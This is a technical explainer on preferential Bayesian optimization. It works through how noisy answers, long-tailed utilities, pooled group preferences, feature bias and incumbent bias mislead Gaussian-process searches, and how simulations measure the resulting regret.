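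A large penalty gives a single answer a lot of influence. Under the probit, a gap of 3s is the best fit only if about 740 answers agree with it for every one that disagrees. In a session of a few dozen answers, one mistake is therefore enough to greatly shrink the estimated gap. Suppose the prior standard deviation of the gap between A and B is 3s. If A wins all ten comparisons, the Laplace approximation estimates a gap of 2.3s. If the person presses the wrong button in one of the ten, the estimate is 1.2s. The kernel then also lowers the estimates for options that resemble A.

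Collecting more answers does not recover the true gaps if the share of random answers stays the same. When 5 per cent of answers are random, a true gap of s is estimated as 0.93s, 2s as 1.68s, 3s as 1.94s and 6s as 1.96s. The estimate cannot exceed 1.96s because the random answers prevent the better option from winning more than 97.5 per cent of the time.

This ceiling can also distort the utility function enough to reverse the order of two options. Suppose that A is better than C by 6s, B is better than M by 2s, and M is better than C by 2s, so A is better than B by 2s. If the person compares only A with C, B with M, and M with C, the model eventually places A 1.96s above C. But it places B 1.68s above M and M 1.68s above C, so B ends up 3.36s above C and 1.40s above A. This happens because the ceiling shrinks the two small gaps less than the single large one. Comparing A with B directly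 would reveal the mistake, since A would win 95 per cent of the time.

The error rate can also differ between options. Sinaga, Martinelli and colleagues (2024) criticise the usual assumption of equal noise in *Heteroscedastic Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Informative Noise Distributions*, because a person may know more about some pairs than about others. Suppose A is 3s above a typical option and easy to judge, while B is 4s above it but hard to judge, so the person answers at random in 10 per cent of B's comparisons. Against typical options, A's lead appears as 3s and B's as only 1.64s. B's estimate is consistently too low even though the person has nothing against B.

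So large errors at a uniform rate mainly reduce the information in the comparisons, since they don't favour any particular option. They cause bias when they affect some options more often than others, or when the comparisons link options through chains of unequal length.

The closest experiment on a Gaussian process comes from a student report, *Exploration of Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Kim, 2025). Kim simulated people who gave wrong answers 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 per cent of the time, fitted a probit Gaussian process to their answers, and used EUBO to choose the questions. Each of 20 runs had 100 questions, on two standard test functions, one with one input and the other with two. Regret was lowest at the 1 per cent error rate, but it did not rise steadily as the rate increased.

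Kim concludes that even minimal bias significantly harms the search, but the evidence is weaker than that, partly because the results show no clear pattern above 1 per cent. The wrong answers were also random, so they were noise rather than bias in the sense used here. Kim says they occurred between points with comparable function values, so the runs may have contained few large errors.

In a second test, Kim repeated an experiment by Astudillo and colleagues in which errors follow a logistic curve, using a test function with six inputs, 150 questions and 50 repetitions. The final regret was about 0.63 with both new code and the original authors' code, above the published range of roughly 0.32 to 0.56. Kim could not explain the difference. The test had no matching run with Gaussian errors, so it doesn't show how the longer tail affected the result.

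### A few outstanding options

In the second case, the utilities have a long tail, with most options about equally good and a few far better. The person makes no unusual mistakes. Suppose one option is 3s above the typical option and another is 6s above it. The first beats a typical option 99.87 per cent of the time and the second practically always, so both will usually win all their comparisons with typical options.

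The first option has an 87 per cent chance of winning 100 such comparisons in a row, and the second is almost certain to. A run of 100 wins therefore favours the larger lead by odds of only 1.14 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 2,200 straight wins.

Comparing the two outstanding options directly is much more informative. They differ by 3s, so one answer favours the correct order over an equal gap in the opposite direction by 740 to 1. But random questions rarely include this pair, because if two options out of 100 are outstanding, only one of the 4,950 possible pairs contains both.

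When an option wins every comparison, the answers set no upper limit on its utility, so only the prior keeps the estimate finite. If the gap between the option and a typical rival has a prior standard deviation of s, the Laplace estimate of the gap is 1.5s after 10 straight wins, 2.4s after 100 and 3.1s after 1,000, whether the true gap is 6s or 60s. A Gaussian prior also makes extreme utilities very improbable. Log prior density is 4.5 lower at three standard deviations from the mean than at the mean, and 18 lower at six.

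The kernel flattens the peak further if the outstanding option has ordinary neighbours. The common squared-exponential kernel sets the correlation between two options' utilities to exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the options and ℓ is the length-scale. Options half a length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.88, so the prior makes a large gap between their utilities very unlikely.

The table shows how strong this effect is for an outstanding option that has one rival on each side and wins all of its comparisons. It gives the option's estimated lead over each rival when s = 1 and every utility has a prior variance of 1.

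| Distance to each rival | 10 wins over each rival | 100 wins over each rival |
|---|---|---|
| Very far apart, so nearly uncorrelated | 1.93 | 2.75 |
| One length-scale | 1.32 | 2.25 |
| Half a length-scale | 0.42 | 1.35 |

The answers in each column are identical, but the estimated lead after ten wins over each rival is more than four times as large for distant rivals as for close ones. If the true lead is 6, all the estimates are far too low. If nobody has compared the neighbours, the model instead estimates them too high, because their estimates rise with the peak's. A neighbour half a length-scale from the peak receives 88 per cent of any increase in the peak's estimate that comes from comparisons with distant options.

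A shorter length-scale ℓ would allow a sharper peak. But ℓ is usually fitted to all the answers, and most of those may come from regions where utility changes slowly. Shortening ℓ everywhere would also make each answer less informative about other options.

The Laplace approximation can add to the flattening. Benavoli and colleagues illustrated this with the function cos(5x) + exp(−x²/2), which is highest at x = 0. They compared the exact posterior with the Laplace approximation, using the same prior and the same seven error-free comparisons for both. The Laplace approximation heavily underestimated the utility at x = 0.19 relative to the exact posterior, even though the option at x = 0.18 had won both of its comparisons. The function has several broad hills and no exceptional spike, so the example shows only that the approximation can lower a peak. The exact posterior means would also be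 somewhat higher than the values in the table above.

The person's answers are unbiased throughout. But the comparisons lose information about how much better the best options are, and the kernel makes the model systematically underestimate their lead. Comparing the best options with each other would recover their order, even if the size of their lead remained uncertain.

### A minority with strong preferences

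Pooling the answers of two groups with different tastes mixes their win rates, just as drift mixes one person's earlier and later aims. Suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer A to B by 1 unit of utility, and 40 per cent prefer B to A by 10. B's mean utility is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4, but if everyone answers without error, A still wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. The probit model infers that A leads by 0.25s, and more answers reduce the uncertainty in that estimate.

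Noise changes this result. With s = 1, people who favour A by 1 pick B in 16 per cent of comparisons, while people who favour B by 10 almost never pick A, so A's win rate falls to 50.5 per cent. Once s exceeds about 1.03, B wins more often than A, and at s = 10 it wins 61 per cent of the time. People with strong preferences answer more consistently, so the win rates carry some information about preference strength. They do so only because everyone in this example has the same s. In real data, someone may answer inconsistently because of carelessness rather than indifference.

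Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed what happens when a model pools such answers. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but is missing from the model's inputs, such as who is answering. Hidden context can also vary within one person, as when Benavoli and Azzimonti's fictional Alice judges room temperatures sometimes by how relaxing they are and sometimes by how well they suit exercise.

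Their main theorem concerns the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a separate score for every option, and a small penalty on large scores. Under these conditions, the fitted scores put the options in the order of their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats the others:

BC(x) = average over y of P(x beats y)

The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it. The theorem holds because, at the best fit, each option's average predicted win rate must match its average win rate in the data, apart from a small correction for the penalty. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so ranking the options by score must give the same order as ranking them by average win rate in the data.

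The majority's favourite wins the Borda count when there are only two options, but it may lose when there are three. Suppose that 60 per cent of people rank A above B above C, 40 per cent rank B above C above A, and nobody makes mistakes.

| Option | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
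| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both rivals, but B has the higher Borda count, so the fitted model puts B first. Without C, it would put A first. B benefits because everyone ranks it above C, even though C is nobody's favourite.

Voters can exploit this. If the 60 per cent who favour A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 per cent, C's rises to 50 per cent, and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider this incentive to misreport a weakness of pooled preference learning, since people can introduce bias on purpose.

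The Borda count depends little on how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count equals its average percentile across each person's own distribution of utilities. If those utilities are roughly normal, moving an option from average to one standard deviation above average raises its percentile by 34 points. Moving it from three standard deviations above average to six raises its percentile by about 0.1 points, even though this raises the mean utility three times as much. When a few options are outstanding, comparisons with typical options saturate in the same way.

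In one of their examples, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly wealthy users who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information slightly inconveniences most users but greatly helps a few. Its mean utility is high and its Borda count is low, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

The two measures agree if each option's utility varies around its mean independently and with the same well-behaved distribution. The fitted scores then rank the options by mean utility. Thurstone's simplest model meets this condition, but it fails when a minority has extreme feelings about one option.

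No algorithm that sees only anonymous comparisons can recover the order of mean utilities in every case, however much data it has. In the example with two groups, if the 40 per cent preferred B by 0.1 instead of 10, they would give the same error-free answers, but A would have the higher mean utility by 0.56. The problem resembles the impossibility of separating f from b, except that here every answer is honest and nobody's judgment needs correcting.

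Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the theorem in a simulation with options between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its value a. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden variable makes the utility either 2a or zero, with equal probability. The mean utility is therefore a everywhere, and the best option on average is 1. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the mean. By Borda count, an option just below 0.8 ranks highest, and the option at 1 ties with the one at 0.45.

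Pooling can also produce a compromise that nobody likes. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated one person who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee, with the hot-coffee drinker answering 60 per cent of the questions. A neural network that treated the answers as one person's learned a preference for lukewarm coffee, because the iced-coffee drinker chose lukewarm over hot and the hot-coffee drinker chose lukewarm over iced. When the simulated answers came from a single person who liked both extremes, a model of the same kind recovered both preferences.

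Whether the pooled result is wrong depends on how much each person's utility should count. In the example with two groups, B maximises mean utility, but a majority would vote for A. Calculating the mean requires a common scale on which one person's 10 is ten times another person's 1, and comparisons do not provide one. Siththaranjan and colleagues accept that giving little weight to extreme preferences can be good or bad, since catering to the most extreme part of a population could be dangerous. Asking more questions about A and B would measure the disagreement more precisely but would not resolve it.

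### From Borda counts to the Gaussian process

The Borda theorem does not hold exactly for the probit Gaussian process, because it relies on the matching of average win rates, a special property of the logistic curve. In a probit fit, each mismatch between a predicted and an actual win rate is weighted by a factor that grows with the predicted gap, from 1.6 at a gap of zero to 3.3 at a gap of 3s. This can change the order of options with similar Borda counts. It does not change the order in the three-option example, where a probit model fitted to equal numbers of each pair still puts B ahead of A by 0.22s, although A wins 60 per cent of their direct comparisons.

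The Gaussian process also differs from the theorem's setting because of its kernel. The theorem allows every option its own score, whereas the kernel pulls the scores of similar options together, so a group's strong reaction to one option also affects the scores of its neighbours. Because a search selects which pairs to compare, an option's average win rate depends on which other options it was compared with. In the three-option example, A would come first if the search never included C in a comparison.

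Some methods use a Borda-like average on purpose. For example, González and colleagues recommend the option with the highest average predicted chance of beating a rival. This rule would favour broadly acceptable options even if the model predicted every pair perfectly.

The case that long-tailed preferences mislead a Gaussian process therefore rests mainly on derivations like these and on results for other models. Kim's simulations test random wrong answers. Neither those simulations nor the experiments on pooled answers test a Gaussian process on data with a few outstanding options or a minority with extreme preferences.

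## Why can the search settle on a near-optimal but wrong option?

A search can end at the wrong option in two ways. First, the option that looks best to the person may not be the one that is best for them. Even a perfect search then finds the wrong option, and more questions only make the model more certain of it. Second, the answers would eventually lead to the right option, but a few early mistakes make everything near it look poor, so the search stops testing that region. More questions can correct this if they include options from that region.

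### A shifted target

Suppose that each option has a fixed bias, so that the answers follow g = f + b. Let x̂ be the option with the highest apparent utility and x* the option with the highest true utility. Because x̂ maximises g,

f(x̂) + b(x̂) ≥ f(x*) + b(x*)

and rearranging gives

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ b(x̂) − b(x*)

The left side is the simple regret of recommending x̂, so the person loses at most the bias in favour of x̂ minus the bias in favour of x*. If no bias exceeds ε in either direction, the regret is at most 2ε, regardless of the shape of f or the number of options.

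For example, let x be the brightness of an image on a scale from 0 to 1, with f(x) = −10(x − 0.7)², so the best brightness is 0.7. Suppose the person's judgments are biased towards darker images by b(x) = −2x. The slope of g is −20(x − 0.7) − 2, which is zero at x = 0.6, so the search ends there. The true utility at 0.6 is −0.1, so the regret is 0.1, half of the 0.2 that the bound allows. True utility ranges from −4.9 to 0 on this scale, so the regret is about 2 per cent of the range.

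More generally, if f(x) = −a(x − x*)² and the bias is a straight line with slope β, the apparent peak lies β/(2a) away from the true one and the regret is β²/(4a). The regret is proportional to the square of the slope, so halving the slope in the example to 1 cuts the regret from 0.1 to 0.025. Close up, most smooth peaks look like parabolas and smooth biases look like straight lines, so a small bias usually leads to a near-optimal answer. But small losses can add up across features. If ten features contributed separately to utility and each had the bias in the example, the total regret would be 1.

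The result also depends on the curvature a. If the person cares less about brightness (a = 1), the same bias moves the apparent peak to −0.3, outside the scale. The search then ends at 0, the worst option available.

### Why bias decides the last comparisons

An option at distance d below the peak loses ad² in utility but gains βd from the bias. Close to the peak, where d is less than β/a, the gain is larger than the loss. In the example, this applies to options less than 0.2 darker than the best brightness. The table shows how often the best option, 0.7, beats darker rivals when s = 0.2.

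| Rival | How much worse it really is | Bias in its favour | 0.7 wins without bias | 0.7 wins with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.60 | 0.80 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.60 | over 99.9% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 98% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.65 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 55% | 35% |

Early in a search, when the options are far apart, most answers are right and the search quickly narrows to the region around the best option. The later comparisons are between options that are close together, and in these the person picks the worse option more often than not.

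In an efficient search, many of the comparisons are between options with similar utilities. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) explains the statistical reason for this. As with the outstanding options earlier, lopsided comparisons reveal little about the size of a gap. The paper measures this difficulty by the reciprocal of the logistic curve's slope, which is 4 when two options have equal utility but exceeds 22,000 at the largest gap if utilities range from −5 to 5. Its algorithm therefore moves towards closely matched pairs as it learns. This works well against random noise, but a small bias can reverse the answer on those same pairs.

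A search can also spend too long on close pairs because of how it defines uncertainty. If two options are equally good, the next answer stays as unpredictable as a coin toss no matter how often the person has compared them. A search that always chose the pair with the least predictable answer would therefore keep returning to such pairs. González and colleagues instead base exploration on the model's uncertainty about the probability that one option wins, which falls as answers accumulate. This avoids wasted questions but does not remove the bias in the answers.

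### When the peaks are far apart

A small bias moves the recommendation only a short way when utility has a single peak, but with two peaks it can move the recommendation to a completely different option. Suppose the peaks have true utilities of 1.00 and 0.95, and a bias of 0.06 favours the lower one. The apparent utilities are then 1.00 and 1.01, so the search ends at the wrong peak. The regret is 0.05, just inside the bound of 0.06. With a bias of 0.04, the lower peak's apparent utility would be 0.99, and the search would still end at the correct peak.

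If s = 0.2, the better peak wins 60 per cent of direct comparisons without the bias and 48 per cent with it. Either peak could come out ahead in a session of a few dozen questions. It would typically take about 1,700 direct comparisons for the model to assign a 95 per cent probability to the wrong peak being better. In a short session, then, the bias mainly removes the evidence that would have favoured the better peak.

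When there are many candidates, the search also tends to select those with the most favourable bias. For example, 100 unrelated options might have independent, normally distributed true utilities and biases, both with mean zero, and with standard deviations of 1 for utility and 0.5 for bias. The option with the highest apparent utility then has an average bias of +0.56 and an average true utility of 2.24, compared with 2.51 for the best option. The expected regret is therefore about 0.26, even though the biases average out to about zero across the whole set.

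### A region the search abandons

The search can also go wrong when the person has no systematic bias. Suppose the first question compares L and R, which are so different that their utilities are uncorrelated under the prior. Each utility has a prior variance of 1, and s = 1. R is in the best region and its true utility is 1 higher than L's, but the person picks L, which happens 16 per cent of the time.

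The formula for a single answer gives a rise of 0.46 in L's estimate and an equal fall in R's. With a squared-exponential kernel, estimates fall by 0.41 for options half a length-scale from R and by 0.28 for options a full length-scale away. The estimate for an untested option far from both L and R stays at zero, so one wrong answer makes the whole region around R look worse than regions far from any tested option.

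With the updated means and variances, the acquisition function, EUBO, scores a comparison of L with a distant untested option at about 0.80, and a second comparison of L with R at only 0.58. The search will probably try other regions before it returns to R, and it may run out of questions first.

Thompson sampling returns sooner because it picks options in proportion to their chance of being best. The table covers the case where L beats several options near R in a row and those options are similar enough to count as one. The last column is the exact posterior probability, under the same prior, that R's region is better than L despite those losses.

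| Wrong answers in a row | Chance of this if R leads by s | Chance of this if R leads by 0.5s | Probability that R's region is better, according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 20% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 10% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 3% | 4% |

After one wrong answer, R's region ranks above L in one random draw out of five. After three wrong answers, it does so in about one out of 26. Thompson sampling will therefore often return to R's region within an ordinary session, although strong options elsewhere would delay this. Independent mistakes also rarely come in long runs. But if the person is still anchored on the first option or has not settled on an aim, early errors tend to be in the same direction, so the middle columns understate the risk.

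Greedier rules are less likely to return to a region with low estimates. Expected improvement, for example, scores a question by how much its answer should raise the estimated value of the best option, and questions about such a region rarely score well. González and colleagues warn that this rule tends to over-exploit, meaning that it stays with options that already look good.

In *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested search methods in simulations where the answers contained random noise but no bias. (This is not the Xu group that studied language-model judges.) They report that one method got stuck in local optima because it considers only utility functions that agree with every past answer, and so treats each mistaken answer as correct.

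On Branin, a standard test function, that method's final option after 30 steps was on average 2.20 of the function's standard deviations below the optimum, compared with 0.31 for Xu and colleagues' own method. On another function, Beale, that method came within 0.10 of the optimum. The hard constraint is a plausible explanation, but the methods differed in several other ways, and Xu and colleagues did not test the constraint separately.

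Some methods stay in one region by design. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) develops searches for problems with so many adjustable settings that exploring everywhere would take too long. One of them starts from the winner of a single comparison, estimates the direction in which utility rises, steps that way and repeats. In the paper's experiments, local search reduced the total loss during the search when it started in a good region. But if the first answer is wrong, a search like this may climb the lower of two peaks in utility, and small uphill steps will not take it to the higher one.

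Further exploration corrects the error if the search returns to the region before its questions run out and the person's later answers are right more often than wrong. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* treats systematic exploration as essential in a related problem, where a learner inherits comparisons that may be biased and then collects its own. If the new answers share the old bias, however, returning to the region only improves the estimate of g, and the search still ends at the shifted target.

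### The advantage of the current best option

Many searches compare a new option with the best one so far. *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison* (Ignatenko, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2021) uses this design for tuning hearing aids. Each trial compares the setting that won the previous trial with an alternative, so the user may hear the same setting many times.

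Suppose that familiarity adds c to the apparent utility of the current best. A challenger that is truly better by Δ then wins with probability

Φ((Δ − c)/s)

If c = s, an equally good challenger wins only 16 per cent of its comparisons. A challenger that is better by 0.5s wins 31 per cent, instead of the 69 per cent it would win without the bias, and a challenger must be better by a full s to win half. The search can therefore stall at an option within about c of the best.

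This bonus goes to whichever option is the current best, whereas a feature bias stays with particular options. If X is better than Y by 0.5s, X wins 93 per cent of the time when it is the current best and 31 per cent when it is the challenger. The search can therefore keep Y because it found Y first.

The harm depends on how the search uses the answers. If the winner of each comparison becomes the new current best, X has a 31 per cent chance of replacing Y, and is then hard to replace. But the search may compare X with Y only once before moving on to other challengers. If the search instead pools all the answers in a Gaussian process, and X is always the challenger, the model estimates with growing certainty that X is worse than Y by 0.5s.

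In *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues (2026) choose both options in a pair by independent Thompson draws, so neither has a special role. They argue that this symmetry is often desirable, and sometimes necessary, when people or language models do the judging. It does not remove the bonus entirely, since a person may still recognise an option they have tried before. The design that Ignatenko and colleagues use creates the conditions in which a preference for the current best would matter, but it does not show that people have that preference.

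### What the regret guarantees prove

Several groups have proved that searches of this kind eventually find the best option. Their theorems mostly bound cumulative regret, the sum of how far each option shown falls short of the best. If this sum grows more slowly than the number of comparisons T, the average shortfall approaches zero. The bounds depend on the maximum information gain Γ(T), which is the most that T observations could reveal about the utility function under the chosen kernel. For very smooth kernels, such as the squared-exponential, Γ(T) grows only as a power of log T.

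| Method | How it chooses a pair | Bound on cumulative regret, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Pits the previous option against the one that could plausibly beat it by the most | (Γ(T)T)^(3/4) |
| Kayal and colleagues | Takes the most uncertain pair among options it has not eliminated | (Γ(T)T)^(1/2) |
| Lazzaro and colleagues | Makes two independent Thompson draws | Γ(T)T^(1/2) |

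When Γ(T) barely grows, halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes about 16 times as many comparisons under the bound of Xu and colleagues and about four times as many under the other two. Kayal and colleagues note that their bound is of the same order as the best bounds for searches that receive numerical scores. Lazzaro and colleagues match the known bound for ordinary Thompson sampling with scores. Their method can choose each pair using all earlier answers, whereas that of Kayal and colleagues uses the answers only at the end of each round. Xu and colleagues also prove that the option recommended at the end approaches the best one, as do Kayal and colleagues.

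All three papers assume that x beats y with probability L(f(x) − f(y)), where L is the logistic curve and f is the true utility. They also assume that f is smooth in a sense defined by a known kernel. Xu and colleagues, for example, keep the set of utility functions that fit the answers almost as well as the best-fitting one. They can prove that f stays in this set with high probability because f generated the answers.

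With feature bias, g generated the answers. If g meets the same smoothness condition, the theorems still hold with g in place of f, so they guarantee that the search finds the option with the highest apparent utility. In the brightness example, all three methods would converge on 0.6, and their cumulative regret, measured by true utility, would keep growing by about 0.1 per comparison. A method with a better bound is guaranteed to reach the wrong option sooner. If no single function g fits the answers, as with a bonus for the current best, the theorems do not apply.

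This can happen during a search with the algorithm that Kayal and colleagues propose, which permanently removes options at the end of each round. With a budget of 1,000 comparisons, the four rounds use 32, 179, 424 and 365 comparisons, so the first options are removed after only 32.

The algorithm removes an option when the upper confidence limit on its chance of beating some rival falls below one half. Kayal and colleagues prove that the algorithm keeps the best option with high probability if the answers follow f. In the brightness example, however, the best option, 0.7, beats 0.6 only 31 per cent of the time. Once the algorithm has estimated that win rate to within 19 percentage points, it removes 0.7, and no later answer can bring it back.

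### Guarantees that allow for a wrong model

*Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) proves what a search can still achieve when its model is wrong. In this setting, the search receives a numerical score that is the sum of a smooth function, an unknown shift and noise. The shift is fixed for each option, can differ between options, and is at most ε in size. This is the same structure as g = f + b, with scores in place of comparisons.

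Their bound on cumulative regret contains the usual terms, which grow more slowly than T for sufficiently smooth kernels, and an extra term of order εT√Γ(T). Dividing this extra term by T leaves ε√Γ(T), so the bound does not guarantee that average regret will reach zero. They also show that some regret of order εT is unavoidable, using the example of a function that is zero everywhere except at a single point, which a search over a continuous range will almost surely never try.

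Bogunovic and Krause prove a formal version of ending at a near-optimal but wrong option. One of their algorithms removes options in phases, using confidence intervals that ignore the shift, and it can lose the best option after the first phase. But with high probability, each phase leaves an option whose utility is within a constant times ε√Γ(T) of the best one available when the phase began.

They also identify where the usual proof fails for optimistic searches, which pick the option with the highest plausible value. Asking about an option reduces the model's uncertainty about it. But when the model is misspecified, the regret also depends on the uncertainty at the true optimum, which the search may never ask about. A shifted target can therefore also cause the search to abandon a region.

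The upper bounds do not transfer directly to comparisons, because their proof relies on the model's estimate being a linear function of the scores. However, a simple example shows that some loss is unavoidable with comparisons. Suppose that A has utility ε and bias −ε, while B has utility −ε and bias ε. Both have an apparent utility of zero, so each wins half the time. Swapping A's values with B's does not change these win rates, so no algorithm can tell the two cases apart. Choosing the wrong option gives a regret of 2ε. Choosing at random gives an expected regret of ε, and no search can guarantee less in both cases.

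Related work allows an adversary to corrupt the scores by a total amount C over the whole search. Bogunovic and Krause treat their problem as the case C = εT. If C stays fixed while T grows, as with a few mistakes at the start, the average damage per question shrinks. A fixed bias adds to C with every question, so the average damage persists however long the search runs.

### Judging progress by the model's own estimate

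Nobody can calculate the regret in a real session, because f is not observed. The software can report only quantities from its own model, such as the estimated utility of the leading option or the expected improvement from another question. Ignatenko and colleagues object that expected improvement treats the model's current estimate of the best option as correct, although it may be far from what the person prefers. A search can therefore converge by this measure without reaching the person's true preference.

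The objection applies to other measures of progress too. Xu and colleagues recommend the option from the comparison about which their model has the least uncertainty. At the end of a long search in the brightness example, the model would have very little uncertainty about options near 0.6, and the expected improvement from further questions would be close to zero, so the search would look finished.

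Ignatenko and colleagues propose tracking the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true answer probabilities and the model's predictions. This is a better test because it can expose a poor fit. But feature bias leaves the fit perfect, so in the brightness example the divergence can reach zero while the regret is still 0.1. Xu and colleagues suggest allowing more complex utility functions whenever the observed answers become too unlikely under the model, but that check also can't detect a bias that leaves the fit perfect.

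An abandoned region is easier to detect than a shifted target because the model's uncertainty stays high in the region but is low at a shifted target. After the single wrong answer about L and R, the standard deviation of R's utility is still 0.89, compared with 1 before the question, so a map of the model's uncertainty would show high uncertainty around R.

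## How is the failure measured in simulation?

Regret is how far a recommendation falls short of the best option, as measured by f. Nobody can observe f in a real person, but in a simulation the researcher chooses it, so the software can calculate regret exactly. A program called a simulated user answers the questions in place of a person.

### Building a simulated user

A simulated user needs a known utility function, a rule for turning utilities into answers, and an injected error. In the brightness example from the previous section, the utility function is f(x) = −10(x − 0.7)² on the interval from 0 to 1. The simplest rule is to pick the image with the higher f. To inject the bias towards darker images, the program instead picks the image with the higher f(x) − 2x. The search receives only the answers, and the researcher scores its recommendation on f.

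Many researchers take f from a collection of standard test functions, which are formulas with a known maximum. Others fit f to the answers of real people. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses both methods. For one of its six problems, people said which animation in each of 100 pairs of particle effects looked more like fire. The researchers fitted a model to those answers and treated it as the true utility. But if the people had a feature bias, the fitted function is already closer to g than to f, and the simulation includes their bias in the true utility.

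The injected error can take several forms. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) simulates users who pick the worse option 10 per cent of the time, however much the options differ in utility. The team chose this rate because it was roughly what they had seen in pilot studies with data scientists and engineers at Meta. Astudillo and colleagues used a logistic curve, which produces most errors between options of similar utility. Both kinds of error are undirected, meaning they favour no particular option, whereas a directed error, such as the pull towards darker images, favours the same options every time.

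### What each measure misses

Suppose a model has learned the biased brightness preferences perfectly, so that its estimates match g and the search recommends 0.6. The table shows how this result scores against the true and apparent utilities.

| Measure | Scored on f | Scored on g |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regret | 0.1 | 0 |
| Distance to the best option | 0.1 | 0 |
| Rank correlation over the whole interval | 0.86 | 1 |
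| Share of random pairs in the right order | 86% | 100% |
| Share of 95% intervals that contain the gap between two options | falls towards 0% | about 95% |

The regret from recommending 0.6 is 2 per cent of the utility range on f, as before, but zero on g, because 0.6 is the best option on g. A search that recommended the truly best brightness, 0.7, would have a regret of 0.1 on g. Scoring a simulation on g would therefore penalise the right answer and miss the failure. Astudillo and colleagues score the recommended option on f, as does *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026), a more recent comparison of search methods.

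Simple regret measures only the quality of the recommended option, and the way researchers average it can hide rare failures. Astudillo and colleagues average the logarithm of regret over many runs, which is convenient for comparing how fast methods converge. Suppose nine runs end with a regret of 0.01 and one ends at the wrong peak with a regret of 1. The ordinary mean is 0.109, but the mean of the logarithms corresponds to a regret of only 0.016.

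Distance to the best option shows that the search stopped in the wrong place, but not how much value was lost. In the earlier example with peaks of 1.00 and 0.95, the search can end far from the best option and lose only 0.05. When a function has several equally good maxima, the distance should be measured to the nearest one.

Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 when they agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In the brightness example, it is 0.86 overall but −1 between 0.6 and 0.7, where f rises while g falls. The model therefore gets the order wrong in the range that determines the recommendation. The overall correlation stays high because most options lie outside that range and the model ranks most of them correctly.

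The share of pairs that the model puts in the right order has the same weakness. The biased model reverses a pair only when the midpoint between the two options lies between 0.6 and 0.7, as it does for 14 per cent of random pairs. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) reports regret and "global ordinal accuracy" separately, so a reader can see when a model has learned the general shape of the preferences without finding the best option, or the reverse.

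A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often claims are true, so about 80 per cent of the claims it gives an 80 per cent probability should be true. Calibration depends on which claims the researcher checks. With s = 0.2, the simulated user picks 0.7 over 0.6 in 31 per cent of comparisons. A model that has learned g predicts 31 per cent, so it is perfectly calibrated about the user's answers. But the same model is almost certain, wrongly, that 0.6 is the better option. Its interval for the gap between the two options narrows around −0.1, while the true gap is +0.1.

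Scores based on predicting answers have the same limitation. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) simulated people choosing between gambles. Their choices followed cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities, but one of the fitted models assumed expected utility theory, in which they do not. After each of 100 questions, the study scored how well the model predicted the answers to all 200 possible questions. That score can reveal a model that cannot reproduce the choices, but it would not reveal a feature bias, because g reproduces the choices perfectly.

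In the simulation by Ignatenko and colleagues, the error in the estimated utilities and the model's uncertainty fell together. Theory predicts this because they sampled the answers from the same user model that the software assumed. In the brightness example, the uncertainty would also fall, but the root-mean-square error would level off at about 0.58, even after adjusting for the arbitrary constant in the utilities.

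### Simulations with random errors

Astudillo and colleagues tested how random errors affect a search. Their acquisition function, qEUBO, extends EUBO to questions with more than two options and is identical to it for pairs. They set the noise so that the simulated user would err in 10, 20 or 30 per cent of comparisons between random pairs from the best 1 per cent of options. The three test problems were the six-input Ackley function, the fire animation, and a set of real preferences over 100 kinds of sushi. Each run began with four random questions per input, followed by 150 that the algorithm chose. They ran Ackley 50 times and the other two problems 100 times each.

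Every method did worse as the noise increased. qEUBO did best at every noise level, and its lead was largest at the lowest. This fits a theorem in the same paper, whose guarantee weakens as the noise grows. When each question compares two options, the value of the question qEUBO picks is at least that of the best possible question with error-free answers, minus 0.28λ, where λ is the scale of the logistic noise.

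The 30 per cent error rate applies only to comparisons among the best options. Kim gives λ = 0.2943 for Ackley at the highest noise level. With that value, an option that is better by 0.25 loses 30 per cent of its comparisons, but one that is better by 1.35 loses only 1 per cent. Early in a search, when most gaps are large, the simulated user is therefore wrong much less than 30 per cent of the time.

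*Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* sets its noise the same way, at 10 and 30 per cent. Its preferred method outperformed nearly all the others over the first 100 questions at both noise levels. These benchmarks are good evidence about which methods cope with noise, but they don't test bias, because the better option in every pair still wins more often than not.

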